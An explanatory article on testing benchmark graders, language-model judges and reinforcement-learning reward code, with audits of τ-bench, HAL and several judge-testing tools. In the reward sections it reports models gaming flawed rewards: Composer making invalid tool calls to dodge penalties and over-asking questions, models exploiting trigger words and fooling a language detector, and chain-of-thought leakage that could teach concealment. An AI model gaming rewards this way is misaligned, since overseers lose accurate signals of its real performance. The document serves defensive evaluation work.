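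In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to its description, the tool checks that the line is active, but the code for this check is switched off. When the program called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80. No reference solution adds data to a suspended line, so replaying the reference solutions would never have revealed the fault. The researchers built 1,120 runs that do, and the grader rewarded the forbidden purchase every time. After they repaired the tool, the same runs failed. The number 1,120 is a result of how they built the test, not a measure of how many tasks the fault affects in practice.

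The program missed most of the faults the researchers planted. In 29 of 33 misses, a rule covered the fault but none of the generated calls triggered it, as could happen with the decimal zeros in the pencil grader.

MedAgentBench, another of the benchmarks, uses simulated medical records. Its tool returns a success message to the agent for each change to a record, although no code makes the change, and the grader accepts that message as evidence. The benchmark's paper documents this simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. A round-trip test would reveal the simplification on the first attempt.

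### Four errors on HAL and τ²-bench

Liu audited the code around the grader, which controls when to grade, what to log and how to rescore old runs. HAL had seemed an unlikely place for errors in this code because its shared harness was designed to eliminate common implementation bugs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), which introduced HAL, describes 21,730 runs with that harness. Liu recomputed scores and costs from the logs that HAL and τ²-bench had published, without running any agents.

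HAL reported double the true cost for many runs. An agent often calls a model through a wrapper library, and HAL's logging system then makes one entry for the wrapper and another for the request inside it, both with the same token counts. The harness added up every entry. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had a total exactly twice the correct figure, and 46 had the correct total. HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but Liu calculated $74.99. The doubling depended on the agent program and the model's provider, so it distorted comparisons of value for money.

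The most consequential error was scoring ungraded runs as zero. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two agent programs, Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and the general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. But τ-bench grades a run only if the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited, and the customer usually didn't send the signal, so the grader never ran and the harness stored a zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

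Liu graded the remaining episodes by replaying the agents' own actions. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the gap between the programs closed. Generalist still trailed on seven of the nine models, but each model had too few runs for a reliable comparison.

Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, where τ-bench passes a run for leaving the data unchanged. This leniency also helps the do-nothing agent, though Tool-Calling had benefited from it all along. On tasks that require a change, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu found the required change among the agent's own actions in all 23 newly passed episodes of this kind, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures. HAL should have reported 0.43 under τ-bench's rule, but that rule has its own problems. HAL's *Benchmark* page for these tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults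 in their grading or specification.

HAL also logged the grader's actions as the agent's. τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution in the agent's environment, which puts the reference actions in the same list as the agent's actions, and HAL stored the whole list as the agent's work. This affected 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record contained the complete reference solution. A model trained on these records would be trained partly on the reference solutions. The extra actions are hard to remove because they are sometimes in the middle of a record. Liu first looked for them only at the end and missed 73 episodes.

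The last error affected old τ²-bench runs scored again with newer code. The re-grading command detected "solo mode", which has no simulated customer, by checking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The command printed warnings but continued, and the four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score.

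Other changes in τ²-bench's re-graded scores came from deliberate revisions. The maintainers' announced corrections to the banking grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 verdicts, in both directions. The changelog listed the revised tasks but included no warning that old and new scores were not comparable.

Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three, and HAL's pages now carry notes about them. The airline page describes Generalist's scores as a lower bound, and the cost note says the overstatement varies between rows. By 3 November, the team had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived records. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check was awaiting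 approval.

### Random tests for the same errors

The tests in the table are extrapolated from the causes Liu identified, and they show what a randomised check would have needed. They were not part of Liu's audit, which used no random inputs.

| Error | Random input | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled costs | A log of calls with known costs, some with extra wrapper entries | Adding a wrapper entry does not change the total |
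| Missing grades | A correct run with a randomly chosen ending | The verdict stays the same, or the harness reports the run as ungraded |
| Grader's actions in the log | An agent that makes a random number of known calls, including none | The stored list contains exactly those calls |
| Faulty re-grading | A saved run with a random agent name, mode and software version | Every replayed call returns what it returned originally |

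The cost test would fail on the first log with a wrapper entry. A do-nothing agent is enough to test whether the grader's actions get into the agent's record, which should be empty. This test works only if the run ends in a way that triggers grading and the reference solution contains at least one action.

The other two tests depend more on what the tester thinks to include. If the program chooses among five endings with equal probability and one of them prevents grading, 14 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it. But the ending that caused the trouble came from an agent program that τ-bench's developers had not written, and they could easily have left it off the list. Collecting endings from the logs of many agent programs is safer. Similarly, the re-grading test should use the names of every agent that the software supports, because saved runs by the standard solo agent alone would not have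 revealed the problem.

Requiring the same score before and after re-grading is too strict when the benchmark's rules have changed on purpose. That check would have flagged the announced banking corrections as well as the telecom error. Comparing the replayed calls with the originals is a better way to find faults in the replay, because a new scoring rule should not change what a tool returned. The program can only list differences between verdicts for a person to read.

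### Action order, file formats and software versions

Some graders reject a correct run because a harmless detail differs from the reference solution. *Harbor-Index* had to relax a grader in GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated assistant tasks, because it failed correct agents over the order of events when the order didn't matter. A program can test for this fault by swapping two independent actions in a correct run. If the end-state check finds the same result, the grader's verdict should not change.

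File formats cause similar trouble. In spreadsheet tasks from another benchmark, SkillsBench, the grader rejected correct answers because it compared them with outdated stored values. The Terminal-Bench team fixed this by making the grader recalculate its spreadsheets. A tester could save one correct spreadsheet from several programs, with and without stored formula results, and check that the grader passes every version.

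Even an unchanged run can get a different verdict when the software around it changes. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported fixing 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks in version 2.1. Nine depended on outside software or data that had changed since release, even though the team had pinned the version of each task's main environment. Eight had too few computing resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. After all the repairs, the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, improved by 12.1%. The maintainers fixed another 19 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

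Resource limits are easy to randomise. The tester can rerun the reference solution and several recorded correct attempts with different amounts of memory, processor time and network delay, and investigate any verdict that changes. The tester can also vary software versions, but only among those that already exist. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Tests run at release could not have included these later changes, so the only way to catch such failures is to rerun the known correct solutions later.

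## Testing language models used as judges

Code can check whether a payment went through, but not whether a summary is faithful to its source or an email sounds professional. For such questions, many benchmarks use a second language model, called a judge. The judge scores an answer or picks the better of two, following instructions and often a rubric (a list of criteria with points).

A tester can still edit an answer, have the judge score both versions, and check whether the score changed as it should. But a judge can give the same text two different scores, so the edit may not be the cause of a small change. When a test fails, the tester also has no formula to inspect. Emmett and Goldman could trace a strange result to a hard-coded number, whereas someone testing a judge can only change the instructions, the rubric or the model and try again. The correct effect of an edit also depends on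 the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao point out in *SANE* (2026) that adding a relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage.

### How much verdicts vary

Developers often set a judge's temperature to zero, which tells the model to pick its most likely next word every time and should, in theory, make its verdicts repeatable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested this on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers. It reran the same judge (GPT-4.1) with the same answers and instructions. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Close calls changed most often. On a rerun, 43% of ties changed, compared with about 5% of the clearest wins and losses.

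Some judges are much more consistent than others. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found that they changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts. Instructions also affect consistency. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But the judge also called more than twice as many ties, so its consistency doesn't necessarily make it a better judge.

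Scores on a scale also vary randomly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment with 29 questions and two judges in which the judges' own randomness accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. A single score of 9 for one answer and a single 8 for another is therefore only weak evidence that the first answer is better.

### Setting a tolerance

One of Ludwick and Hsiao's tests for a toxicity judge starts with a neutral text about a neighbourhood programme. The edited version adds that a residents' group functions "at roughly the level of a daycare room" and needs its documents in large print, with pictures. This is insulting but contains no swear words. The edited text should not get a lower toxicity score than the original, apart from noise:

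s_edited ≥ s_base − ε

The tolerance ε (epsilon) is the largest fall that the tester will attribute to chance. The tester sets it by scoring unchanged texts repeatedly. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York lecture on medical measurements, explains the calculation. Suppose a judge scores 20 texts five times each on a scale from 0 to 100. The tester calculates the variance of the five scores for each text, averages the 20 variances and takes the square root to get s, the typical spread of repeated scores. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so 95% of these differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s. The tester uses this value as ε, so if s is 3, ε is 8.3. A fall of 6 points after the insult would then be within the tolerance, while a fall of 15 would probably indicate a fault.

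Even with a well-chosen ε, one violation can be noise. If an edit has no effect on the judge's average score, about 2.5% of single comparisons will still show a fall larger than ε. A tester who runs ten such comparisons has a 22% chance of seeing at least one. The solution is to score each text several times:

```
base = mean(judge(text) for _ in range(4))
edited = mean(judge(add_insult(text)) for _ in range(4))
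assert edited >= base - epsilon
```

Averaging four scores halves the noise, so ε can fall from 8.3 to 4.2, and the test can find smaller faults.

The calculation assumes that the noise is the same along the whole scale, and the York lecture recommends checking this. A judge's scores may vary less near 0 and 100 because they can't go past the ends. If so, the tester needs a separate ε for each part of the scale. Ayyagari's and Yorke's results also suggest making a new estimate whenever the judge or its instructions change.

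A judge that gives every text the same score passes the insult test, so the tester also needs a test that requires the score to rise by more than the noise.

Repeated scoring of unchanged texts also provides a baseline for measuring the effect of edits that shouldn't matter. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, had a judge score 250 items from 1 to 10 and ignored changes of up to one point. The judge's verdict changed in 4.0% of repeats without an edit and in 15.9% of cases after the researchers reordered the rubric's criteria. One item's average score over several calls fell from 9.5 to 2.0, which is far too much to be noise. Repeats alone would not have revealed this kind of weakness. On another benchmark, a small judge model changed its verdict in less than 0.5% of repeats but in about 15% of cases after harmless edits.

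### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that runs a fixed set of tests on any judge. One language model makes the edits for these tests, another checks them, and a person can then accept, correct or reject each one.

| Test | Change to the answer | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
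| Label flip | It now breaks the rubric | The verdict reverses |
| Format | Blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | None |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning in other words | None |
| Length | Longer or shorter, with the same facts | None |
| Repeat | None | None |
| Score levels | A new answer for each level of the scale | The judge gives that level |

Dev and colleagues tried four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. The judges did worst on Persuade, a collection of school essays with scores from 1 to 6. On average, they gave the expected score 37.5% of the time on unchanged copies of the essays, and 35%, 40% and 52.5% of the time after the three kinds of format edit. Dev and colleagues conclude that judges cope better with changes in meaning than with changes in format, but given the low rate on unchanged copies, noise could account for most of the apparent sensitivity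 to format. Each test also used only ten essays. If a judge gets four out of ten right, the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate runs from 17% to 69%.

The tool can also edit agents' logs. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, it edited 16 logs so that they violated the rubric. Three of the judges caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. People had to correct 14 of the edited logs before the judges were tested, mainly because safety training interfered with the edits the model wrote. On the other three benchmarks, the reviewers accepted the machine-written edits unchanged.

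A fixed set of tests can be wrong for a particular judge. For example, a judge passes the length test if its judgement doesn't change with length, but a judge of concision should prefer the shorter version. Hassell and colleagues' tool uses a language model to choose suitable tests, and it left out length edits for one judge because the rubric rewarded depth.

### SANE: new tests for each judge

Ludwick and Hsiao's tool, SANE, writes its tests from scratch for each judge. It starts with six general requirements:

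- monotonicity: for example, more toxic text should not score lower
- subadditivity: in the usual sense, a whole should not score more than the sum of its parts
- repeatability: the same text should get the same score
- robustness: irrelevant changes should not matter
- dynamic range: the judge should use enough of its scale
- calibration: scores should match the actual degree of the quality

The tool then works as follows:

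1. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 reads the judge's instructions, its code and some sample texts, and lists the abilities the judge needs. For toxicity, one is recognising insults without swear words.
2. The agent applies the general requirements to each ability and writes recipes. A recipe describes an edit and its expected effect on the score.
3. The agent uses each recipe to write test cases from the sample texts. A recipe and its cases form a test family.
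4. Another model, GPT-5.2, answers three questions. Does the recipe fit what the judge is supposed to measure? Does the edited text contain the requested change? Does the expected effect apply to this particular pair of texts? GPT-5.2 answers each question three times, and the majority counts.
5. If at least six of ten sampled cases pass all three questions, the family is valid. The judge then scores the valid cases.

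Ludwick and Hsiao tested five judges, one each for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. They left out repeatability because testing it requires no new text. For comparison, they ran RAND's tool with the same model and sample texts, and without human review.

| | SANE | RAND's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate families | 133 | 35 |
| Recipe fits the judge | 108 | 25 |
| Valid families | 77 | 21 |
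| Valid families that exposed a fault | 31 | 10 |

A test case from SANE had a 0.568 chance of passing all three questions, which Ludwick and Hsiao call its joint validity. This is the product of three rates: 81.2% of recipes fitted the judge, 70.8% of the cases from those recipes contained the right edit, and the expected effect applied to 98.7% of the correctly edited cases. Carrying out the edit was the weakest step. RAND's tool had a slightly higher joint validity of 0.606.

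SANE's own developers ran the comparison, which favours SANE mainly because it writes more tests. Forty per cent of SANE's valid families exposed a fault, compared with 48% for RAND's tool. If only families with ten valid cases out of ten are counted, SANE's lead shrinks to 22 families against 14, and 8 of SANE's exposed a fault against 7 of RAND's. SANE's clearest advantage is that it found faults in all five judges, while RAND's tool found none in the professionalism and toxicity judges. The comparison also left out human review, which RAND's researchers had relied on heavily for agent logs.

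The count of 31 may include some noise. Ludwick and Hsiao ran each judge only once per text and counted even one violation among a family's valid cases as a fault. They give no value for ε, so it is hard to say how many violations would disappear on a rerun. Edits that should raise a score leave more room for noise than edits that should have no effect, so the 22% chance of a false alarm in ten comparisons is closer to a worst case, provided ε is large enough.

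The best evidence for SANE is its agreement with human labels. Ludwick and Hsiao used 11 models as faithfulness judges and ranked them by how many of SANE's tests they passed. They also ranked the models by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a set of summaries labelled by people. Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with the FaithBench ranking was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for RAND's tool.

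Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 11 judges. The rough 95% intervals are 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and −0.5 to 0.7 for RAND's tool. SANE's ranking also used 165 test cases, compared with 55 for RAND's tool, and pass rates from fewer cases separate similar judges less reliably. The result supports using SANE's faithfulness tests to compare judges, but a set of tests can rank judges well even if a fair number of the individual tests are wrong. Ludwick and Hsiao did not repeat the ranking for the other four criteria.

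### Planting defects to test a rubric

Sometimes the fault is in the rubric. *MUBRIC* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses mutation testing to find and repair such faults. If a rubric covers an important quality, damaging that quality in a good response should lower the score.

To get realistic defects, Yang and colleagues had a language model compare the better and worse responses to 1,000 tasks and turn the differences into 201 kinds of defect, such as leaving out a required point or breaking a chain of reasoning. For a new task, Mubric writes a rubric and a good response, then plants suitable defects in copies of the response. Another model checks that each defect is present and makes the response worse. A judge then scores the original and the damaged copies. Mubric counts a defect as detected if the total score falls by at least 8 points out of 100 or the score on one criterion falls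 by at least 2. If a defect goes undetected, Mubric revises the rubric and keeps the revision only if it penalises the defects more.

In one example, the task was to give a recipe for tahini. The planted defect was a claim that toasting sesame seeds removes all their oil. The first rubric checked the ingredients and the steps, and the damaged recipe scored 100, the same as the original. After Mubric added a criterion about false claims and tightened another about quantities, the damaged recipe's score fell to 87.5.

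Because scores are noisy, Mubric rescores each undetected defect three times and takes a majority vote. It doesn't rescore detected defects, so a chance fall of 8 points can make a rubric look better than it is. The judge might also mark down any edited text, even when the edit is harmless. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) describes a control for this in tests with computer programs. The researchers planted bugs and also made edits that provably don't change a program's behaviour, such as adding a comment, to compare the judge's responses to the two.

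Yang and colleagues then tested the finished rubrics on 703 tasks, each with two responses and a label for the better one. Judges using Mubric's rubrics gave the better response a higher score 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the best of six other methods. This is an improvement but still a modest result, since choosing at random would be right half the time. The gain does seem to come from the planted defects. With one of the two judge models, accuracy was 47.9% with the first rubric and 51.8% after Mubric's revisions. It was 45.4% when a model revised the rubric without seeing any defects, and 44.2% when Mubric used defects made up by a model instead of ones taken from real responses.

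### When models write and check the tests

In SANE, one language model writes the tests, another checks them, and a third is the judge under test. If all three misinterpret "professional" in the same way, the judge will pass, and if only the first two do, SANE will report a fault in a judge that was right. Asking GPT-5.2 three times and taking the majority answer reduces random mistakes (a 10% error rate would fall to 2.8%), but it doesn't correct a misinterpretation that GPT-5.2 repeats every time.

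The model that writes the test cases also affects the results. Hassell and colleagues had two models carry out the same list of edits, then tested the same judges on both sets. The share of verdicts changed by harmless edits differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average between the two sets, but the detection rate for planted defects differed by 7.5 points. In one case, a judge caught 48.6% of one model's defects and 67.6% of the other's. A detection rate therefore depends on how obvious the writing model makes the defects, as well as on the judge.

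Repeating a test does not reveal whether the test itself is wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, took 99,099 tests that language models had failed and ran each one nine more times. The models failed only 28% of the tests all ten times, which is a good reason to repeat a failed test. In the sample of failures they checked by hand, the most common cause of a false alarm was a bad edit, such as a misspelling that made a question unreadable. Of the failures with bad edits, 46% occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. A tester who trusts only the most consistent failures may therefore end up with a larger share of bad tests.

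Models that validate tests have done well when people have checked their judgements. *FaithformBench* (2026) reports that four people agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9% of 219 cases in which a model had planted an error in a step of mathematical reasoning. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 had rejected an edit that the person accepted. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports 94% agreement between experts and a language model on whether an edit had preserved a question's meaning. However, these judgements are easier than deciding whether a sentence is professional. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human labels would give an independent estimate of their validator's errors.

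Even a small validator error rate could matter, because a bad test is more likely than a good one to produce a violation. Suppose the validator, GPT-5.2, approves 1,000 test cases and 40 of them are bad. If the judge produces violations on 5% of the good tests and 50% of the bad ones, the tests will report 48 real faults and 20 false ones. So 29% of the reported faults are false, even though 96% of the approved tests are good.

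People should therefore check the violations first. If they read each pair of texts without seeing the scores and answered SANE's three questions, their answers would show how many of the reported faults came from bad tests. They should also read a random sample of the passed cases, to see how often bad tests go unnoticed, and of the rejected cases, to see whether GPT-5.2 throws away good tests, perhaps including the subtle ones that judges are most likely to fail. At least two people should label each case. If they often disagree about whether an edit makes a text less professional, the criterion is too vague for the test to have a correct answer and needs a more precise definition.

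## Testing reward code before training

A judge that wrongly passes one answer in 1,000 adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to a benchmark score. If developers use the same judge as reward code, training makes the wrongly passed answers more common, and they can become most of what the model writes.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, reinforces a lone false positive on a hard problem especially strongly. The model writes several responses to one task, and GRPO makes each more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a problem, and the reward code gives one of them 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer that passed has an advantage of about 2.6. If four of the eight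 had passed, each of those four would have had an advantage of only 1.

### A flipped sign

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. The reward was based on people's choices between continuations. To keep the text readable, the researchers subtracted from it a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the original model's.

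*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a code change flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to write text that was negative but still natural. The human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

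Two comparisons test the signs:

```
assert final_reward(happy_text) > final_reward(bleak_text)
assert final_reward(text, kl=1) > final_reward(text, kl=5)
```

The first test would have failed in 2019, provided that `final_reward` is the number that training maximises. It needs very few random draws, because a flipped sign affects every pair of texts. The second test catches a penalty that rewards the model for drifting away from natural language. It might well have passed in 2019, since the model's text stayed fluent.

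Neither comparison would catch a sign error in the code that updates the model. To catch one, the tester can reward a harmless word for a few training steps and check that the word becomes more common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the environment, the reward, the advantage calculation and the loss function separately before training. Its example environment test runs for 100 steps and checks, among other things, that the reward is a number of the right type. A reward of −1 in place of 1 would pass that check, so the comparisons are still necessary.

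### Ten thousand samples against an optimiser

Suppose an untrained model produces a faulty response with probability 0.00001, and that response scores 1 point more than all the others, which score the same. A tester who draws 10,000 responses from the model has a 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%, chance of seeing the faulty one. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 draws.

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal policy, meaning the set of output probabilities that achieves this maximum, has a simple form:

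new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

An extra point of reward therefore multiplies the odds of the faulty response by exp(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability under the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.98% |
| 0.03 | 300 trillion | over 99.9999% |

The 2019 project set β to 0.1 and 0.03 for its two summarisation tasks, but the effect of a given β depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

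A clean random test is weak protection against this. At β = 0.05, a response with an original probability of one in 485 million would end up with a probability of about 50% after training. The tester would need about 1.5 billion clean draws to be 95% confident that no such response exists. At β = 0.1, the tester would need about 66,000, which is feasible for reward code that takes little compute to run.

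The calculation assumes that no other response scores as high as the faulty one, but in pass/fail reward code, correct answers also score 1. If the model already solves the task 20% of the time, the probabilities of correct and faulty responses grow by the same factor, and the faulty one reaches only about 0.005%. A false positive is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the model can hardly ever solve. But if a bug gives the faulty response 2 where a correct answer gets 1, its probability at β = 0.05 rises to 99.996%. A simple check that no reward exceeds the intended maximum is therefore very valuable.

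The calculation also describes the end point of ideal training, which a real run may never reach. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* found a significant gap between its trained models and the ideal policy after two million samples, though longer training closed most of it. More importantly, training can't reinforce a response that the model never produces. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on 128,000 responses (256 per step for 500 steps). A run of that size would have a 72% chance of producing the faulty response at least once if the fault applied to every task, but only about a 1.3% chance if it applied to one task in 100.

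### Rewarding an error or failing to penalise it

Some faults reward the model for doing something wrong. Others give a flawed response the same reward as a good one. In AppWorld, for example, a response that makes duplicate payment requests gets the same reward as one that doesn't, and Abrich expects training neither to correct nor to encourage the duplicates.

Leaving a failure unpenalised can encourage it if the alternative is likely to be penalised. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on real users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the training code originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never receive a negative reward. If success earned a hypothetical reward of 1 and failure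 earned −1, an attempt with valid calls and a 20% chance of success would be worth −0.6 on average, while a discarded attempt would be worth 0. The developers fixed the fault by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

A test of the grader alone would have missed this, because the grader never received the discarded attempts. The tester has to take recorded failures, insert an invalid call at a random point in each, run both versions through the whole training pipeline, and check that the edited attempt does no better than the original.

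Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward function after monitoring showed that the model was editing less. Random inputs would not easily reveal this fault, because asking a question is often the right thing to do and the problem was that the model did it too much.

OpenAI accidentally rewarded ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality for using metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the reward signal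 and filtered its training data, but that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

A tester would probably not have thought to write a test about goblins, but could score a large sample of responses and rank words by how strongly their presence correlates with the reward, much as Emmett and Goldman ranked a spreadsheet's inputs. The tester can then replace any surprising word near the top with a neutral one and score the text again.

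Reward code can also read something it shouldn't. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed an error that gave reward code access to the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, in about 8% of training episodes. Developers check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and rewarding or punishing it could teach a model to conceal things. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected the model's reasoning. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for not preventing it after a smaller exposure during the training of Opus 4.6.

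A tester could easily have found this fault with a version of the =NA() trick for spreadsheets, by putting a unique random string in the reasoning and searching for it in everything the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, checking 36 random episodes gives a 95% chance of finding the leak. The affected episodes all came from computer use, office tasks and some science and engineering tasks, so a tester who tried only mathematics or coding problems could have missed it.

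Anthropic checked its training environments before training and found numerous problems, including possible ways to earn reward without doing the task. The company hasn't measured how many problems these checks miss, but it knows that some got through.

### How wrong verdicts affect learning

The effect of wrong verdicts depends on whether the model can learn to cause them. Random errors strike all correct answers with one fixed probability and all wrong answers with another. Their combined effect on learning depends on a single number:

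J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the average difference in reward between a correct answer and a wrong one. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), models learn when J is above 0, make no progress at 0 and get worse below 0. Reward code that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.8, so the model should still learn, but more slowly.

The experiments that Gupta and Joshi review mostly agree. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. In a programming experiment with a J of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 with mostly false positives, 16.0 with mostly false negatives, and 20.8 with error-free rewards.

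Systematic errors depend on what the response contains, so a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues added such errors to a correct checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with the correct checker. When the checker also passed any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the result.

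The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much its errors harmed training. In one experiment, the checker passed answers that were close to the correct one. Within about 50 steps, it was passing nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and learning stalled because almost all responses got the same reward. Passing near misses on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer false positives at the start but worse final results. Trigger phrases that were rare at the start usually mattered less, which supports the caveat about responses that training never samples, but rare phrases that tended to accompany correct reasoning could still become more common along with it.

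Systematic false negatives were less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. The false negatives typical of rule-based checkers still do harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting them raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Egashira and colleagues planted their faults, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the false positives that occur naturally in MBPP, the set of Python problems. Zhang trained a small model on 250 of the problems twice, once with the original tests as the reward and once with about 100 extra tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points. The false positives did not become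 more common during training. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, so larger models, or models trained for longer, might learn to exploit the same weak tests.

Zhang's experiment also provides the most direct evidence for checking reward code before training. For each problem, Zhang drew 16 solutions from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false positives that training later rewarded. Gupta and Joshi add that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those false positives.

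### What needs a directed search

Random tests are good at finding common faults. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics, tool calls and code. These checkers passed between 56% and 87% of the wrong responses in the test. With faults this common, two random tries were enough to find a false positive in 94 of 100 mathematics trials.

Wrong signs are just as easy to find, and so are unbounded rewards if the inputs include extreme values. For example, code that rewards speed by dividing the old running time by the new one gives an enormous reward when the new time rounds to almost zero. Crashes that count as successes take a little more thought:

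```
reward = 0 if error > tolerance else 1
```

If the error calculation fails and returns "not a number", the check for whether the error is too large evaluates to false, and the answer gets full reward. A tester can make each stage of the grading fail at random and check that no answer passes when a stage has failed.

A clean result may also mean that the test never reached the code in question. In Ray's test, jsonschema, a standard tool for checking structured data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls. But it couldn't parse any of them, so the test doesn't show whether it would reject a wrong call that it could parse.

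Finding rare faults requires a search guided by the reward, as training is. Ray repeatedly kept the response templates that scored best and varied them. With the faulty mathematics checker, the average reward reached 0.97, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of the responses. With the stricter checker as the reward, all the rewarded responses were correct by its standard, but the average was 0.76, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have preferred the faulty checker.

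Automated adversarial audits use directed search to find flaws in whole benchmarks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report finding 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks using one such audit tool, BenchJack.

Even a directed search has to be repeated after repairs. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that sometimes passed empty answers. In five of ten training runs on mathematics problems, the model being trained collapsed, mostly into writing nothing. Retraining the judge on the inputs that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but another search found new inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

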